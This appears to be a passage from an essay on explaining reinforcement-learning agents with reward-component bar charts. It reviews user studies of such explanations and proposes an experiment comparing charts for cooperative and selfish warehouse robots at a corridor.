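Bars that add up to an agent's total value can still mispredict its rewards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an agent played a strategy game, and its bars predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its values included the expected penalties for doing so again. The trained agent no longer acted at random and seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Its bars still added up, but they would not have matched the rewards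 in a simulation of it.

Finally, A should change its choice when the reason for it disappears. The other three bars add up to −2, so A should wait if B would gain more than 2 points from scanning and go if B would gain less. The engineer can test this by leaving fewer shelves for B to scan, if A can observe the difference. The explanation passes if A switches close to the predicted point and doesn't switch when the engineer removes B's 1-point gain from less delay. If A waits no matter how little B has to scan, it may have learned to wait at corridors.

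Subtracting the scanning bar on paper can't replace this test, because it only repeats the chart's arithmetic. Retraining A without the scanning reward can't replace it either, because retraining produces a different policy.

A caption that describes the future should be checked separately against the simulation. If it states that B would have yielded, the simulation should show B yielding. Ordinary action values aren't enough for this check. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) gives the example of a simulated taxi with two different but equally good plans, which those values can't tell apart.

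### What people learn from reward bars

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues invited 124 people without AI training to two-hour laboratory sessions. Participants watched the strategy game, in which the agent attacked one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. One group saw reward bars for every possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before any explanation of it appeared, so the researchers could test what people had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

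The group that saw both reward bars and maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group, but the groups that saw only one of them did not. With the groups combined, people who had seen bars did significantly better than those who hadn't ($p = 0.012$), while the effect of maps was weaker ($p = 0.086$). Only eight people noticed that the agent gave too much weight to avoiding harm to its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars helped people find this error even though they predicted the trained agent's rewards poorly.

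The explanations did not consistently improve people's predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the maps emphasised. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

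Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with summaries of an agent's behaviour. They analysed answers from 127 people who judged driving agents and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Half the conditions showed reward bars beside still images, and half showed short videos without bars. The scenes came either from a program that picks moments when the choice of action matters most or from random sampling. Participants decided which of two reward components, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, each agent prioritised.

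People who saw reward bars answered significantly more questions correctly in both games. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and made no significant difference overall when added to the bars. It may have helped when an agent's rewards were similar in size. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants were right 55% of the time with bars and important moments, and 44% with bars and random moments. Without bars, they were right 26% of the time with important moments and 18% with random ones.

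Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured reward bars because its questions were about the preferences that the bars display. In Pac-Man, they had also used the component values to help decide which answers were correct. Their agents learned by the method of van Seijen and colleagues, which trains each component towards its own best action, so the bars might not match simulated returns. People can evidently learn an agent's priorities from a chart even when its numbers do not reliably predict returns.

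Adding videos of what would follow the chosen action and an alternative seems to help more than showing the bars alone. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Among 115 participants, those who saw both bars and videos got 64% of the answers right, compared with 45% for bars alone and 42% for videos alone. In a second study, 49 people tried all three formats. They again answered best with the combination, but 26 of them ranked it last.

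People's opinions are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they have learned. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. When shown the agent's predicted total reward at each of the next 40 steps, they were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from an agent trained to lose lives, the only one with negative rewards. Answers marked "confident" were right 36.9% of the time, only slightly more often than those marked "neutral", at 32.6%.

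### Studies with several agents

All of these experiments explained one agent at a time. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested explanations for teams in which each robot acts on its own local observations. The method uses task order rather than reward components. It records the order in which each robot completes its tasks and combines these records into a diagram of which tasks come before others. If the records don't settle the order of two tasks, the explanation uses the word "may".

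The program answers "When", "Why Not" and "What" questions. Asked "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?", it might reply that task A must be complete and that task B may also need to be complete. A "Why Not" answer identifies the missing conditions, and a "What" answer lists the tasks that follow or may follow.

In one study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw the robots' individual diagrams side by side. In another, 21 participants did significantly better on all three types of question with the answers than with merged explanations of the individual robots. Some of that improvement probably came from extra information, because the merged explanations left out anything uncertain.

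Participants had to work out from the side-by-side diagrams how the robots coordinated. The diagrams could also mislead, because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan. Separate reward charts for A and B could have the same problem. A's chart might show its rewards if B waits, while B's chart shows its rewards if A waits, so both robots would appear to do well from using the corridor first.

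Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, came closer to charting everyone's rewards. For a possible action, their explanation shows every player's expected total return and maps whose interests align. They analysed responses from 23 people about the seven-player board game Diplomacy and from 33 people about a three-player negotiation game. In the negotiation game, people's preferences moved towards the better of two messages in 73% of cases after they saw the explanation. However, the explanation showed which message had the higher expected return, so people could favour that message without understanding why it was better.

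Gyevnar and colleagues asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations, which cover only one vehicle's reward components. Participants rated them at least as highly as good explanations written by other people. They also reported more trust in autonomous vehicles after reading explanations, but the study didn't test whether they could predict what a vehicle would do.

No published study appears to have tested charts that show individual reward components for several agents, so we don't know whether people can use the extra bars or whether a simpler chart would help them more.

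### An experiment to compare the charts

A test could use the corridor robots, with one version of robot A that maximises the team return and another that maximises its own. The first version waits and the second goes. Three types of chart would explain these choices as follows.

| Chart | Team-minded A waits | Selfish A goes |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | A: delivery −2, battery −1 | A: delivery +2, battery +1 |
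| Rewards by type | Work +4, cost 0 | Work −4, cost 0 |
| All agents' rewards | A: delivery −2, battery −1; B: scanning +6, delay +1 | A: delivery +2, battery +1; B: scanning −6, delay −1 |

A chart showing only A's own rewards makes the team-minded A's choice look like a mistake, and a chart showing totals for each reward type, summed across agents, does the same for the selfish A. A longer chart shows all agents' rewards, and for the selfish A it should label B's bars as consequences of A's choice. The experiment would measure how much the two shorter charts mislead people and whether the longer one is too much to take in.

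Each participant would see one type of chart, and a control group would see the same animations without charts. The groups need to be fairly large. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had only 38 participants, too few to reliably detect medium effects. A medium effect is a difference of half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, while allowing for three comparisons between the all-agents group and the others, each group needs

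$$n \approx \frac{2\,(2.39 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 84$$

people. Septon and colleagues kept 127 of 164 participants in their driving study after removing careless responses. At that rate, recruiting 110 people per group, or 440 in total, would leave about 85 in each. They should have no AI training, and a separate study should include warehouse supervisors, who may already know how robots behave at corridors.

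Participants would study 12 decisions by one version of A, with charts, and then predict its choices in 12 new situations without charts. They would then do the same for the other version. Half the group would start with each version. A should wait in half of the new situations, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Towers and colleagues suggest asking ten to twelve questions per explanation, after finding that asking four made their results sensitive to individual mistakes. They also recommend attention checks throughout.

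Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring whether people can predict an agent's actions and goals and identify changes that would alter its choice. For robot A, the questions could be:

- Will A wait or go?
- Would A change its choice if B had fewer shelves to scan, or if A had a fuller battery?
- Whose rewards does A try to maximise?
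- Which robot gained from A's choice, and which lost?
- What would B have done if A had chosen differently?

The main result should be participants' predictions of A's choice. Participants can read who gained and who lost directly off the all-agents chart, so a correct answer about gains and losses may show only that the chart contains the answer. The simulator, not the chart, should determine the correct answers, and every component value should pass the simulation check before the experiment starts.

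Some situations should come in pairs with the same totals by type. In one, A loses 3 points and B gains 7 if A waits. In the other, A gains 7 and B loses 3 if A waits. The team-minded A waits both times, while the selfish A waits only in the second. Someone who has learned only the totals can't predict this difference.

A second round should use eight robots with two components each, which gives the all-agents chart 16 bars. Reward difference explanations may become less informative as the number of factors grows, according to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The following results would be evidence against each chart.

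| Chart | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Own rewards | People predict the team-minded A no better than the control group does, or more often mistake its waiting for a fault |
| Rewards by type | People predict the selfish A no better than the control group does, or give the same answer to both situations in a pair |
| All agents' rewards | People predict no better than with a shorter chart, do worse than the control group when there are eight robots, or expect the selfish A to wait for B's benefit |

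A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a chart is useless. The researchers should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points, and reject a chart only if the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, groups of 85 give a 95% interval that extends about 5 points either side of the measured difference, so a chart with no measured benefit would only just be rejected.
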